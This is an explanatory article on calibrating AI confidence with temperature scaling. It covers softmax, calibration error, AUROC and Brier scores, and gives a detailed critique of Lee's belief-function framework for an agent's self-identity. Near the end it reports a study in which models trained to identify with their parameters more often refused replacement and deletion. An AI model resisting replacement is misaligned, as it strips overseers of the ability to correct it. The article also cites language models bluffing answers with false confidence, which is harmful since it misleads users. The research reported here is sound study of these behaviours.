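# Calibrating an agent's belief about itself with temperature scaling

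## Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Temperature scaling corrects how confident a predictive model is in its answers. A model that picks among several options gives each one a raw score. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, chosen so that the model's confidence matches how often its past answers were right. The method comes from work on programs that classify images and documents. In *Emergence of Self-Identity in AI*, Lee (2024) proposed applying it to an AI agent's beliefs about which of several possible selves is its own. An agent here is any system that takes in information and chooses what to answer or do. The ideas behind the proposal are older than language models, and most apply equally well to a weather forecaster.

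### Degrees of belief

Someone can believe that it will rain tomorrow and believe more strongly that it will rain sometime this month. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* separates full belief, which is all or nothing, from partial belief, which comes in degrees. The dominant way to model partial beliefs is with numbers between 0 and 1 that obey the laws of probability, called degrees of belief or subjective probabilities.

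A traditional way to measure a degree of belief in a claim is to ask the most someone would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A top price of 80 cents indicates a degree of belief of 0.8. The measurement is imperfect because a person on a tight budget may turn down a large bet that she considers favourable, and another may overpay because he enjoys gambling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats betting prices as evidence about degrees of belief, not as the degrees themselves.

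Bets also supply one argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Suppose an agent has a degree of belief of 0.8 that its answer is right and 0.4 that its answer is wrong. It would pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is right, and 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is wrong. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $1.20 to get back $1 whatever happens. Probabilities that sum to one rule out this kind of loss, but an agent can obey the laws of probability and still be 0.99 sure of one falsehood after another, as long as it gives the alternative 0.01 each time. Calibration further requires that the agent's degrees of belief match how often its claims turn out to be true.

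(The phrase "belief function" has another meaning in Dempster-Shafer theory, where an agent's degrees of belief in a claim and in its negation may add up to less than one; Lee's belief function is an ordinary probability.)

### Beliefs about the world and beliefs about oneself

Suppose an agent has to name the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra". Its degree of belief in the claim "my answer is right" is a self-belief, because that claim is about the agent, whereas "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is about Australia.

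Since the agent answered "Canberra", the claims "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "My answer is right" are either both true or both false, and a consistent agent gives them the same probability. They are still different claims, because if the agent had answered "Sydney", the first would be true and the second false. They also depend on different evidence. An atlas settles the first, while the agent's results on its last thousand geography questions are evidence about the second, even for an observer who knows nothing about Australia. Calibration depends on this kind of evidence, which exists because "My answer is right" recurs with every question and is sometimes true and sometimes false, whereas "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is always true.

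Philosophers have found beliefs about oneself puzzling for another reason. A person with amnesia could read a complete biography of himself and still not know that he is its subject. John Perry, David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker argued that beliefs that essentially involve "I", "here" or "now" need a special kind of object, a centred proposition, which specifies both what a world is like and a position within it. This puzzle matters for an agent that is unsure which self is its own, but much less for the belief "my answer is right", which anyone with the answer key can mark as true or false.

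### From logits to confidence

A program that answers multiple-choice questions does not start out with probabilities. It starts with one raw score for each option, a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula known as the softmax turns the list of logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and then divides each result by the total, which makes them sum to one:

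probability of option k = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the logits of the three options. With made-up logits for the question about Australia, the arithmetic goes as follows.

| Option | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Sydney | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1.00 |

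The agent answers with the most probable option, Canberra. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to that answer being right, which here is 0.67. Researchers who study people and animals use the word in much the same way. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, define it as an internal estimate of the probability that a decision is correct. The leading theory is that people's reports of confidence follow this probability, but *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* describes the behavioural evidence as mixed. Calling a softmax probability "confidence" is a convention, and nothing in the formula guarantees that an answer with a probability of 0.67 has a 67 percent chance of being right.

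The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 5 to all three scores in the table changes none of the probabilities. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 widens the gaps, so the agent still answers "Canberra", but its confidence rises to 0.87. Two agents can therefore give the same answer to every question with different confidence each time. Temperature scaling makes use of this and, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out, changes a model's confidence without changing its accuracy.

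### Calibration and overconfidence

Accuracy is the share of answers that are in fact right. Calibration is a relation between accuracy and confidence, and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the perfect case as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Here Y is the right answer, Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the model's answer, and P̂ is the model's confidence in it. The vertical bar means "given that". The formula means that a fraction p of the answers given with confidence p are right. For example, of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right.

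Even a perfectly calibrated agent that gives 100 answers at 80% confidence will often get 76 or 84 right by chance, just as a fair coin seldom gives exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses. Nobody can compute the probability in the formula exactly from a finite number of answers, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and few answers share exactly the same one. Guo and colleagues add that perfect calibration is impossible in practice. Researchers instead report an estimate of how far a model falls short of it.

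The words "for every p" require confidence to match accuracy at each confidence level, not only on average. Suppose an agent gives half its answers with confidence 0.9 and the other half with confidence 0.5, and gets 70 percent right in each half. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.7, but neither confidence level matches the accuracy of its answers. The agent is overconfident in the first half, meaning that its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident in the second, where its confidence is lower than its accuracy.

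Calibration also depends on the mix of questions the model faces, because the probability in the formula is taken over that mix. The same agent can therefore be well calibrated on geography and badly overconfident on chemistry.

Language models provide many examples of overconfidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model gave no numerical confidence, but under that instruction, answering with any date implied that it knew the birthday.

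### Accuracy without calibration, and the reverse

Two agents answer the same 100 questions. The first gets 90 right and states a confidence of 0.99 every time. It is very accurate but overconfident, because a confidence of 0.99 implies one mistake in 100 and it makes ten. The second gets only 40 right and states a confidence of 0.40 every time, so it is perfectly calibrated on these questions even though it gets most of them wrong. Most people would rather have the first agent's answers. The second agent's confidence is a more reliable guide to risk, but it doesn't help identify which 40 answers are right.

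In real networks, too, the more accurate model can be less well calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 categories. They tested LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, and a much newer 110-layer ResNet. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy.

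Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens because of how such networks are trained. A network's training score improves when it puts high probability on the right label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can improve its score mainly by pushing those probabilities still closer to 1. The inflated probabilities carry over to new pictures, on which the network is right less often. In one training run, the network gained accuracy at the expense of calibration, with its error on test pictures falling from 29 to 27 percent while its test probabilities got worse by the usual measure of their quality. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause, but they found that miscalibration goes along with larger networks and with weaker regularisation, the techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely.

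### Acting on a confidence figure

A gap between confidence and accuracy matters because people and machines act on the confidence. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence about an obstacle. Similarly, a diagnostic network with low confidence should refer the patient to a doctor. An assistant working for a user must decide many times a day whether to go ahead, ask, or decline to answer.

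Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a scoring rule that makes the choice precise. It starts from a threshold, say 0.85. A right answer then earns 0.15 points, a wrong one loses 0.85, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering earns on average

0.15p − 0.85(1 − p) = p − 0.85

so the agent should answer when p is above 0.85 and otherwise abstain. Raising the threshold makes mistakes more expensive and silence more attractive.

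The p in this calculation is the real chance of being right, but the agent must decide using its confidence. Suppose it reports 0.95 on a hundred questions, answers them all, and gets 70 right. It earns 10.5 points for the right answers and loses 25.5 for the wrong ones, ending 15 points below an agent that abstained every time. An underconfident agent also scores lower than it could. If it reports 0.80 on questions it would get right 95 percent of the time, it abstains and forgoes 0.1 points per question on average. No scoring rule fixes this by itself. Terven and colleagues note that their rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model has an accurate estimate of its true probability of success.

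Many of the tests that developers use to compare language models give one point for a right answer and none for either a mistake or an "I don't know". This is the same scoring rule with the confidence threshold set to zero, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a large part of why language models go on bluffing after the training meant to stop them, and they want the scoring of the main benchmarks to change. The arithmetic shows that the incentive to guess exists, but it is harder to establish how much of the bluffing it causes. A penalty for mistakes would also do the most good for a model whose confidence is already somewhat related to its accuracy.

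There is some evidence that confidence affects what language models do. Kumaran and colleagues gave several models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded their confidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain and a prompt that urged caution. Models abstained more often on questions where their confidence had been lower, and confidence had a far larger effect than the other factors tested, such as how easily a search could find relevant information. In Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the researchers also measured the difference in internal activity between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then added or subtracted it as the model ran. Boosting the confidence signal made the model abstain less, and suppressing it made the model abstain more. They tested this intervention on only one model, and they excluded a version of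 Llama from the analysis because it abstained only 4 percent of the time. Where the finding holds, an overconfident model will answer when it should abstain, even if no user misreads its confidence score.

Temperature scaling is used to correct the confidence figure, and it raises three questions. What does a temperature change in an agent's beliefs, and what does it leave unchanged? What does a calibration error, a single number computed from a batch of answers, measure? If an agent's confidence matches its accuracy, is that enough for it to know how accurate it is?

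## A belief function over an agent's possible selves

The softmax that turned three logits into degrees of belief about Australia's capital can also assign degrees of belief to three possible selves. Lee built a framework on this idea in November 2024, and the journal *Axioms* published a revised version, *Emergence of Self-Identity in Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2025. The framework sets mathematical conditions under which an agent "has a self". One condition is that the agent believes strongly enough that a particular self is its own, and the temperature controls how strong that belief is.

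### Memories, selves and the link between them

Lee starts with a set of memories and a distance between any two of them. The suggested distance combines the gap in time, the difference in content and the difference in emotional intensity:

distance = √[w₁ × (time gap)² + w₂ × (content gap)² + w₃ × (emotion gap)²]

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers that set how much each difference counts, and the distance can depend heavily on them. For example, Lee's training data includes two memories of a hypothetical artist, who visits a museum at age 10 and finishes a first commissioned portrait at 15. Suppose the content gap is 0.6, the emotion gap is 0.2 and all the weights are 1. If time is in years, the distance is √(25 + 0.36 + 0.04), or 5.04, and nearly all of it comes from the time gap. If time is in decades, the distance is 0.81 and content counts for more than time. For an AI agent,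 Lee simplifies the distance to the ordinary straight-line distance between two memories, each written as a list of numbers.

The possible selves form another set. Each self is also a list of numbers, which describe attributes such as the agent's goals, preferences and internal states, and perhaps its competence at various tasks. Distance is again straight-line distance, so selves with similar attributes lie close together.

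A function called I maps each memory m to I(m), the self that the agent perceives in it. The memory of the commissioned portrait, for example, might map to the self "artist". Lee requires I to be continuous, which means a small change in a memory produces only a small change in the perceived self.

### From distance to degree of belief

I(m) is a single best guess, with no indication of how sure the agent is. The belief function B supplies that. For a memory m and a possible self s, it is

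B(m, s) = exp(−distance(I(m), s) / T) / Z

The numerator is largest for the self I(m), which is at distance zero from itself, and shrinks for selves further away. The temperature T, which Lee writes as τ, sets how fast it shrinks. Z is the average of exp(−distance / T) over all possible selves, and dividing by it makes the agent's degrees of belief add up to one. The formula is a softmax whose logits are the negative distances.

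An average over selves requires a weight for each self. Lee calls these weights the measure μ ("mu"), and they represent the agent's leanings before it considers any particular memory. The probability of a self is its value of B multiplied by its weight.

Suppose an agent has three possible selves, each with a weight of one third. Its memory points to "artist". The distance from "artist" is 1 for "teacher" and 2 for "engineer". The table gives the probability of each self at three temperatures.

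| Self | Distance from I(m) | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artist | 0 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Teacher | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Engineer | 2 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The probabilities at T = 1 match those for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne because the gaps between the logits are the same. A low temperature concentrates belief on the artist, and a high one spreads it across all three selves.

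### The threshold for having a self

In Lee's framework, an agent has a self if some set of its memories meets two conditions. First, the set must be connected, so that a continuous path of memories leads from any one to any other. Second, the function I must assign the same self to every memory in the set, and the belief function B must give that self a value of at least b throughout the set. Lee doesn't fix the threshold b, but suggests a low value for an agent in doubt about its identity and a high value for one with a strong conviction about it.

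Lee also presents a theorem that the self stays constant across such a set, but the theorem assumes that I is constant there, which is nearly the same claim. Continuity alone would not be enough, because someone's self-image can drift from teacher to artist over twenty years without a jump. The conclusion follows from continuity if the possible selves are separate points with nothing in between, like the three in the table, because a continuous function on a connected set cannot jump from one to another.

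Now let the threshold b be 0.7. At T = 1 the agent believes with probability 0.67 that it is the artist, so it has no self. At T = 0.5 the probability is 0.87, so it has one. The change happens at a temperature of about 0.89. The agent's memories are the same above and below that temperature, and the function I links them to the same selves. The top probability approaches 1 as T approaches zero, so a designer could get this agent over any threshold below 1 just by lowering T.

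The effect of a given temperature also depends on the scale of the distances between selves. Doubling every distance has the same effect on the probabilities as halving T, and nothing in the framework fixes the scale. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) defines a self by its memories, beliefs and commitments and by what they do in reasoning and action, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to measure their similarity or weigh them against each other. Fitting T could correct the overall scale of the distances, but not a mistake about whether the teacher or the engineer is closer to the artist.

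Definition 15 in Lee's *Emergence of Self-Identity in Artificial Intelligence* allows T, and any adjustable parts of μ, to be updated so that B appropriately reflects the agent's confidence. This is circular, because B already is the agent's confidence. In a more useful remark after the definition, Lee gives the aim as "aligning the agent's confidence with its actual performance and experiences" and recommends temperature scaling, citing Guo and colleagues.

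If T were fitted to a record of past results so that the agent was calibrated, identifications that passed a threshold of 0.7 would be right at least 70 percent of the time. Lee gives an explicit training rule for the function I, which minimises the difference between the perceived self and the true one, but provides neither a rule for fitting T nor a set of examples to fit it on.

### Problems in the construction

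B can exceed 1, although Lee declares that it lies between 0 and 1. The weights in μ add up to 1 and exp(−distance / T) is never more than 1, so the average Z is at most 1. For the self I(m), B equals 1/Z and is therefore at least 1. In the example at T = 1, Z is about 0.50 and B is about 2.0. B is a probability density, and multiplying it by the weight of one third gives the probability of 0.67. Lee's threshold applies to B and is never above 1, so every agent passes it at every temperature.

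One fix is to apply the threshold to the probability, as the example above did. This works for a finite list of selves. It fails if the possible selves fill a continuous space and μ is spread smoothly over it, because each exact self then has probability zero and no agent ever has a self. One could instead use the probability of all selves within some distance of I(m), but that distance would have to be chosen. For a finite list, an even simpler fix is to give each self a weight of 1, which makes B itself equal 0.67 in the three-self example. Lee's definition calls μ a probability measure, but the assumption that follows it requires only a finite total.

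A more serious problem arises when I(m) is wrong. Suppose I(m) is the artist but the agent is really the teacher. Raising T from 0.5 to 2 lifts the teacher's probability from 0.12 to 0.31, but the artist still leads with 0.51. When the weights are equal, the artist leads at every temperature, because no self can be closer to I(m) than I(m) itself. The artist's probability also never falls below one third at any T, so if I(m) is right less than a third of the time, the agent will always be overconfident.

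Unequal weights can make a different self the most probable. If the teacher has a weight of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, the teacher gets a probability of 0.72 at T = 1 and the artist only 0.25. The ranking here also depends on the temperature, since the artist is again the most probable at any T below about 0.48. Ordinary temperature scaling never changes a model's answer, but Lee's version can, because T divides the distances and not the weights.

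The formula also uses the memory only to find I(m). Two memories that lead to the same self therefore produce the same confidence, even if one is a vivid memory of finishing a portrait and the other a vague impression from childhood. Lee requires I to be constant across all memories for which the agent has a self, so the agent's confidence is the same for all of them. Even when it is calibrated, such an agent cannot tell which of its identifications to doubt.

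Constant confidence makes it hard to fit a temperature. If an agent has one true self throughout the set, then I is either right about every memory or wrong about every memory. If it is always right, the best temperature is as close to zero as possible, which makes the agent certain. If it is always wrong, the best temperature is as high as possible, which spreads the agent's belief in proportion to the weights. A temperature in between can only come from a set in which I is right about some cases and wrong about others, drawn from many agents or from many questions with different answers.

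### What makes a self-belief true

A record of right and wrong identifications requires someone to know the right answers. Lee's training rule for I refers to the true self for each memory but doesn't specify how to determine that self. Some self-beliefs are easy to check. "My answer is right" can be checked against an answer key, and since Lee allows a self to include competence at various tasks, "I am good at geography" can be checked against test results.

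We can also check an agent's beliefs about authorship. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same text into a conversation as the model's own message, the user's message or a system message, then asked the model who had written it. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. Seven of the 25 models tested could recognise their own messages. A message counts as the model's own if the conversation attributes it to the model, even if the model never generated it. A deployed model also relies on this attribution, because the conversation is its record of what it has written.

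Without such a record, language models have done much worse. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed ten models texts written by those same models and asked which model had written each one. The models were right between 10 and 11 percent of the time, and random guessing would have given 10 percent. On the longer texts, 97.7 percent of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though these had written only 40 percent of the texts. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, like an agent whose function I is constant, so it was right only on the tenth of the texts it had written. With ten equally weighted candidates, the best a temperature could do is lower its confidence to 0.10, which would calibrate it without changing its answers.

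A model's name and maker are also matters of record. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists ways models get them wrong, such as claiming that OpenAI created them when another company did. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), a version of GPT-4o accessed through OpenAI's API became confused about its identity when researchers asked which version of Claude it was. Some models in these tests were confident in a false identity, the kind of overconfidence that calibration is supposed to reduce.

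Claims about how an agent tends to behave take more work to check, because someone has to measure the behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) did this on nine evaluations, including one of how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. It compared the measured rates with what the models predicted about themselves from a description of the situation. The average correlation was 0.04, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" with the same questions did no worse, at 0.28. The models' predictions therefore contained little that was specific to themselves. Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour it was trying to predict.

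Other questions about an agent itself have no known answer. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, accept that nobody can settle empirically whether a language model is sentient. They studied whether models believe they are sentient, using classifiers trained on questions with known answers, such as whether the model can process sequences of different lengths. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, proposed training models on questions about themselves with known answers, hoping the skill would carry over to questions about consciousness or pain. They regarded existing models' self-reports as spurious, because a model can produce "I am in pain" by imitating human writing or because its training rewarded such statements. A developer could fit a temperature on the answerable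 questions and apply it to the unanswerable ones, but would have no way to check whether the correction had worked.

"I am an artist" belongs to another group. The language model in Lee's experiment was trained on an artist's memories, including one of visiting a museum at the age of 10, but these events never happened to the model. If "artist" is the right label for it, it is because the experimenter chose it, and the same training on a nurse's memories would have made "nurse" the right label.

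Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, argue that a language model has no natural boundary that fixes what its "I" refers to. The "I" could refer to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the running process, the family of related models, the goal it pursues or its preferences. They stipulated each of these definitions in turn by training five open-weight models on 1,200 questions and answers that stated what the model is and contained no preferences or value judgments. They then told the models about an identical copy running elsewhere and asked whether the copy was them. Before the training, fewer than 1 percent of answers were yes. Afterward, models trained to identify with their parameters said yes 70 percent of the time, and those trained to identify with the running process never did.

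The two groups of models had the same information about the copy, and no further observation could show which was right. A researcher could still score each answer against the definition used in training and fit a temperature to the scores, but the result would measure how well the training had worked. The beliefs do affect behaviour, though that does not show they are true. Models trained to identify with their parameters refused a proposal to replace and delete those parameters 45 percentage points more often than before.

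Lee makes a stipulation of this kind when applying the framework to a language model, setting the stable self equal to the model's parameters at the end of training. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier definition of a self as a list of goals, preferences and internal states. It also makes the true self whatever training produces, so the model cannot be wrong about it and a temperature has no error to correct.

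### The experiment

Lee tested the framework on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small language model from Meta. The training data were 500 synthetic samples, each combining ten memories from the artist's life, from early childhood to professional success. Lee fine-tuned the model on them for 20 rounds with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. After every second round, the model responded 100 times to each of seven prompts. These included questions about whether it had inner feelings and whether it experienced a continuous sense of self across conversations. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each response 1 if it claimed or implied consciousness or self-awareness and 0 if it did not.

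The average score rose from 0.276 before the training to 0.801 after. For the prompt about a continuous sense of self, it rose from 0.06 to 0.87. The prompt about what being conscious means started much higher, at 0.66, and reached 0.88.

These scores are the share of responses in which the model claimed or implied self-awareness, whether or not the claim was true. A model trained on a person's first-person memories unsurprisingly talks more like a person with an inner life. Llama 3.2 3B, a larger model from the same family, had no such training and denied being sentient when Kaiser and Enderby asked it. Lee compared the trained model only with the untrained version. A second model trained on the same memories in the third person would have helped to show whether the effect came from learning the memories as its own or from any training on stories about an artist.

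None of the seven prompts asked the model to choose between possible selves or to give a probability, so the experiment measured neither I nor B. Lee describes the training memories as a connected set, as the first condition requires, but a finite collection of separate points is not connected in the mathematical sense. The evidence for a more consistent self is also weaker than Lee suggests, because Lee writes that the standard deviation of the scores "decreased" from 0.323 to 0.384, which is an increase. The published version contains no fitted temperature or measurement of calibration error, so it does not test the proposal to calibrate an agent's beliefs about its identity.

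*Emergence of Self-Identity in Artificial Intelligence* adds a section on assumptions to the 2024 version, and it describes the representation of memories and selves as points in a space as a modelling convenience. Lee calls the experiment an indirect validation that does not prove the theory, and does not claim that an agent which meets the conditions understands its experiences or is conscious. Lee also leaves open whether the trained identity would remain stable as the model kept learning. If it did not, a temperature fitted to the model's earlier record could soon be out of date.

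## What calibration error measures

Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of calibration, is the average gap between an agent's confidence and its accuracy. An agent can have an ECE of zero without any ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A perfectly calibrated agent can also have a high ECE by chance if its record is short.

### From a diagram to a number

Suppose an agent answers twenty questions. It gives ten answers with 0.9 confidence and gets seven of them right. It gives the other ten with 0.6 confidence and gets six right.

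A reliability diagram groups answers with similar confidence into bins and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If the agent is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The twenty answers give one point on the diagonal, at 0.6, and one well below it, where confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.7. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many answers are in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal may represent three answers or three thousand. To help with this, Lane (2025) adds error bars to the points in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*.

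ECE turns the diagram into one number. It is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × |accᵢ − confᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of answers in bin i, N is the total number of answers, and accᵢ and confᵢ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. For the twenty answers,

ECE = (10/20) × |0.7 − 0.9| + (10/20) × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.10

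Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.20. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends it where people want to avoid risk, because an average can hide one large error. But it depends on a single bin, often one with very few answers, where chance affects accuracy most.

Because ECE uses absolute values, it also doesn't show whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that add up to the total. In the example, the overconfident part is 0.10 and the underconfident part is zero.

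### Zero error without discrimination

Suppose another agent gives the same twenty answers but states a confidence of 0.65 every time. Thirteen of the twenty are right, so its accuracy is also 0.65 and its ECE is zero. It therefore scores better than the original agent, but its stated confidence doesn't help find the wrong answers, as with the earlier agent that always said 0.40.

This agent lacks discrimination. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with a tie counting as half a win.

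The twenty answers contain 13 right and 7 wrong ones, which makes 91 pairs. In 28 of them the right answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6. In 45 the two are tied, and in the remaining 18 the wrong answer has the higher confidence. The AUROC of the original agent is therefore (28 + 22.5) / 91, or about 0.555. For the agent that always says 0.65, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5, which is chance. (Psychologists who study the same ability in people call it metacognitive sensitivity.)

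AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. Changing 0.9 to 0.7 and leaving 0.6 alone would reduce the original agent's ECE to zero but leave its AUROC at 0.555. A single temperature could not make exactly this correction, because it would also change the 0.6.

Discrimination helps an agent that can decline to answer. Under the scoring rule of Terven and colleagues with a threshold of 0.62, a right answer earns 0.38 points and a wrong one loses 0.62. The constant agent answers all twenty questions and earns 0.6 points. The corrected agent answers only the ten questions where its confidence is 0.7 and earns 0.8. The original agent answers the same ten and also earns 0.8, so its overconfidence does no harm at this threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, however, the original agent still answers those ten and loses 1.5 points, while the other two abstain and lose nothing.

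In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100 percent before each rainy day and 0 percent before each dry one. Another says 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first forecaster's predictions distinguish rainy days from dry ones. A third forecaster who says 75 percent before rainy days and 25 percent before dry ones is miscalibrated, though anyone who noticed the pattern could use her forecasts to predict the weather perfectly.

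Foster and Hart also recall a 1998 result by Foster and Rakesh Vohra. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can follow a procedure that guarantees calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather does. Passing a calibration test therefore doesn't prove expertise. An agent judging its own answers can pass even more simply if it knows its overall accuracy, by giving that number as its confidence in every answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that measures based on bins can reward a model for doing this.

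### Scores that a constant forecast cannot win

The Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL) don't have this loophole. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with confidence 0.9 adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. NLL uses the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the same two answers add 0.11 and 2.30. Lower is better for both.

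| Agent | Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.555 | 0.245 | 0.719 |
| Constant | 0.65 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2275 | 0.647 |
| Corrected | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.555 | 0.225 | 0.642 |

ECE is zero for both the constant agent and the corrected one. The Brier score and NLL both favour the corrected agent. To see why, suppose an answer has a chance q of being right and the agent gives it a confidence of p. The expected Brier score is

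q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The agent can't change q(1 − q), but it can reduce (p − q)², which is zero when its confidence equals the real chance and positive otherwise. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, and NLL is strictly proper too. If the real chances in the example are 0.7 and 0.6, the constant agent is off by 0.05 on every answer. This adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to its average score, which is the gap between 0.2275 and 0.225.

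In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. In the notation used above for ECE, with a for overall accuracy, the split is

Brier score = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N)(accᵢ − confᵢ)² − Σᵢ (nᵢ / N)(accᵢ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term measures miscalibration. Murphy called it reliability, which is confusing because a high value is bad. The second term, resolution, measures discrimination and is large when accuracy differs a lot between bins. The last term, uncertainty, is the score of an agent that always states its overall accuracy. For the original agent the three terms are 0.02, 0.0025 and 0.2275, so its score is 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245.

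Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg later used a two-part version, which replaces resolution and uncertainty with a single term called refinement, equal to uncertainty minus resolution. For the original agent, refinement is 0.2275 − 0.0025 = 0.225. A perfect correction would also give the agent a score of 0.225, because changing a bin's confidence doesn't change refinement. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every strictly proper score splits in a similar way. In the NLL column, miscalibration adds 0.077 to the original agent's score and discrimination lowers it by about 0.006.

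The original agent has a worse Brier score than the constant agent, even though it discriminates slightly better, because its overconfidence worsens the score eight times as much as its discrimination improves it. Under a proper score, an agent does best by stating the real chances, but an agent with some discrimination can still score worse than one with none.

The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. A wrong answer at confidence 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier total and 4.6 to the NLL total. At 0.9999, it adds 1.0 and 9.2, respectively. A single wrong answer given with complete certainty makes the NLL infinite, while the Brier score is never more than 1.

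Neither score measures only calibration. The agent that gets 40 of 100 answers right and always says 0.40 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. The agent that gets 90 right and always says 0.99 is overconfident, but its score of 0.098 is much better because it makes far fewer mistakes.

A more accurate model can also get a worse Brier score. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models on four-option questions, uses the Brier score to grade stated confidence and treats lower values as better calibration. Its baseline is a model that guesses at random with a stated confidence of 0.25, which scores 0.1875. A model that gets 60 percent right and always gives a confidence of 0.60 is just as well calibrated and far more useful, but it scores 0.24, which is worse. The uncertainty term a(1 − a) is largest at an accuracy of one half, so a Brier score for "my answer is right"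 is hard to interpret without the accuracy.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

ECE compares averages, so it misses errors that cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin covers confidences from 0.8 to 0.9. Half its answers have a confidence of 0.82, and 90 percent of them are right. The other half have a confidence of 0.88, and 80 percent are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though every answer's confidence is off by 0.08.

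Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. For any set of bins they also construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. Real models are not that perverse, but the effect shows up in practice. Kumar and colleagues took an image classifier whose confidence they had already corrected and measured its remaining calibration error on 25,000 pictures. With 15 bins the error came out at about 0.02. With more bins it came out at least twice as high. (They used the square root of the average squared gap, and report similar findings for ECE.)

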